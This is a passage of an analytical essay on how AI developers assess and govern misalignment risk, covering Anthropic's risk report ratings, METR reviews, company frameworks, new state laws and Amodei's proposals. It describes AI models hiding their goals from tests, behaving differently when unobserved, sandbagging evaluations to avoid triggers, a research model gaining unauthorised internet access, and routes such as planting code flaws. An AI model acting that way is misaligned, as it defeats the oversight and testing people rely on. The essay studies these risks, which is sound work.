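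The August report divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic knows about and kinds that it doesn't. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, collects the ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Harm if it exists | Share of harm that safeguards would miss |
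| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with the harm | Low, rated together with the likelihood | Low |

Anthropic says that the pervasive kind is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These roughly correspond to a low *p* and a *q* somewhat below 1. The middle row matters most for a catastrophe, and it is the only one where Anthropic doesn't rate the harm.

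Anthropic bases its conclusion of "very unlikely" on four supporting claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained these particular models each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. But if a model could hide its goals from the current tests, earlier models in its family might have hidden theirs too, and then the claims based on past experience and on alignment tests would fail together.

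thezvi accepts the conclusion about pervasive misalignment but doubts that the context-dependent kind is much less dangerous, because the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The earlier example of a drug designer that behaves well until it controls an unsupervised laboratory would fall into this category.

The risk ratings in Anthropic's reports are not limits. If the next report rated the risk as moderate, the company's policy would not by itself require it to withdraw a model. The policy commits Anthropic to describing the risk candidly, explaining whether the benefits justify it, and either keeping its safeguards as described or reporting the changes. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" partly to signal that they were not claiming to have met a risk level fixed in advance.

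Ratings of this kind also assume that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. The gap affected protection against misuse, but the claim that harm from misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" depends just as much on monitors working as described.

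### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and said a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Staff use is the stage at which a misaligned agent could first work on the company's own code. The rule followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

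OpenAI says it can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That could lower *q* if somebody notices the problem in time to give the order. Like Anthropic's "strong argument", the reported requirement sets no maximum for the remaining risk.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm. In the February 2025 version that Collman and colleagues examined, a model that reaches such a level can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. Under the framework, Google DeepMind would also re-evaluate a model after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Anthropic's figure at the time was fourfold and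 OpenAI's was twofold.

These triggers work better for misuse than for misalignment. When a test shows that a model has become good at biology, the developer adds filters. But a misaligned agent might deliberately do badly on a test and so never set off the trigger.

### Why the companies avoid numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from the practice of other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic's.

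All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most were vague about who could make or veto important decisions, and several measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards slip across all the companies together. The scores cover written commitments, not actions, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's new review.

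Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks published between 2023 and March 2025 and found that none had a process for estimating probabilities. They think a framework should estimate the chance that the company fails to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that it fails to detect one, and the risk that remains after every safeguard. Anthropic states that its standard safeguards are appropriate for its models. Collman and colleagues suggest reading this as "we believe" they are appropriate, arguing that without those words a test result looks like a fact about the model.

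They also object to frameworks that list known dangers and guard against each one. Blocking 99% of the possible attacks gives little assurance if a capable adversary looks for the remaining 1%. The August 2026 report partly answers this by claiming that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient" and including a section on how its conclusions could be wrong. thezvi rejects the claim. Anthropic examines eight specific routes to catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training of later models, and he thinks that dealing with these is little evidence that Anthropic could handle a route it didn't expect.

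The companies have reasons for avoiding numbers. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, and in 2024 it wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature to say precisely how large a safety margin should be. Koessler and colleagues also caution that a number can look more reliable than the guess behind it.

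Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish its guess and revise it, as NASA does with its estimates of catastrophic failure. They suspect that AI companies avoid honest estimates because the results would alarm investors and politicians. That may be part of the explanation, but the estimates are also hard to make, since no current method can measure a one-in-a-million risk of misalignment. That difficulty is a better reason to publish a wide range than to publish nothing. A company that can call a risk "very unlikely" must have some idea of whether it means 5% or 0.01%, and readers could learn a lot from knowing which.

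### Outside assessors

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information a researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which may be public or private. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, but it has invited reviews the policy did not require, and the terms have improved quickly.

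METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Readers still had to trust that a much more critical review would also have been published.

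A few weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

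In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also checked the rigour of the February report's analysis of automated research and the adequacy of the information. It found no issue severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Claims about automated research are becoming harder to check with tests. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability no longer distinguish its strongest models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report.

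In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

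An assessor inside the company can examine training records and monitoring logs, which outside testers lack and which a model can't easily distort by recognising a test. But this access doesn't give the assessor authority over releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide, so METR can publish its disagreement but can't stop a release. A request to delay a critical review can also matter a great deal when companies replace their models every few months, because customers may have moved on to the next model before the review appears.

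### Laws, codes and the White House Accord

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into duties. The table shows the main requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk |
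| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

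The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the Accord's deadlines. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

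None of these rules is known to set a tolerated level of risk. Levy and Perl looked for one and found no number in any major AI regulation. Koessler and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act as requiring that the remaining risk of certain high-risk systems be "judged to be acceptable", so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. California's law defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely such a harm has to be.

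Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. This gives companies an incentive to be vague. A company that makes a precise promise, such as keeping the risk below one in a million, risks a fine if it fails, while a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. Publishing frameworks helps outsiders notice when a promise becomes weaker. Audits could help more, but an auditor may have little to report if the standard is the company's own vague rules.

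### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls for the law to go further, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government would have the power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

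How much a 90-day wait helps depends on how quickly safety work reduces risk. If the work removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year, as in the main example of the stopping rule, 90 days removes only about 7%. If it removes 90% a year, 90 days removes about 43%. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a system first exists, which would make a short wait at that point more useful than the yearly average suggests. But the length of a fixed wait doesn't depend on what the developer finds, so the wait can end while the safety case still fails.

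Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars and can afford assessments that might ruin a small rival, and it already has the evaluators that its competitors would need to find. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's companies supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which would make sense whether they shared his fears or hoped to keep out newcomers.

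But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting small developers, as New York does, and by having people with no stake in the companies make the decisions. If a misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe, the rules might be necessary even if Anthropic profited from them.

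Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much larger role for government, with the United States taking direct control of developing the most advanced AI. A board with authority from Congress would approve or reject the training of new models. The project would define risk levels at which work must stop, and a team separate from the risk managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This would supply the probability estimate that current rules lack, though a government racing against a rival country might be as tempted as a company to produce a low one.

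### A permitted release and the stricter bars

Releases with very different levels of risk can satisfy the current rules. Suppose a developer honestly reports, in Anthropic's words, that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose also that the second phrase means safeguards would fail 40% of the time, and that misalignment always leads to catastrophe when they fail. The table compares three readings of "very unlikely" with a limit of one in a million and with the stopping rule's results for two planners, one who values humanity's whole future and one who counts only people now alive.

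| "Very unlikely" means | Chance of catastrophe | Below one in a million? | Below 0.03% (whole future)? | Below 8% (people now alive)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2% | No | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | No | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | No | Yes | Yes |

All three rows are consistent with the same published wording, but the risk in the top row is 500 times that in the bottom row. These figures are not estimates for any real model, and they probably overstate the risk from current models, because Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills needed to do harm unnoticed.

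The 8% limit doesn't apply to ordinary products, because it assumes the launch of a superintelligence that could make lives much longer. For the drug designer that adds a month to the average life, another year of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than 1 in 19,000. If that risk is 0.04%, as in the middle row, testing would only have to remove about an eighth of it. A company could skip that year of testing without breaking any of the laws, codes or accords described above, as long as it followed its own framework.

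Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to each flight hour and doesn't translate directly into a limit for an AI release. Aviation's rule against relying on a single safeguard is easier to apply. According to thezvi, the August report concedes that if Anthropic is wrong about its models' covert capabilities, many of its other claims fail too. An aircraft maker whose safety case depended so heavily on one judgement would have to add a safeguard that still worked if that judgement was wrong.
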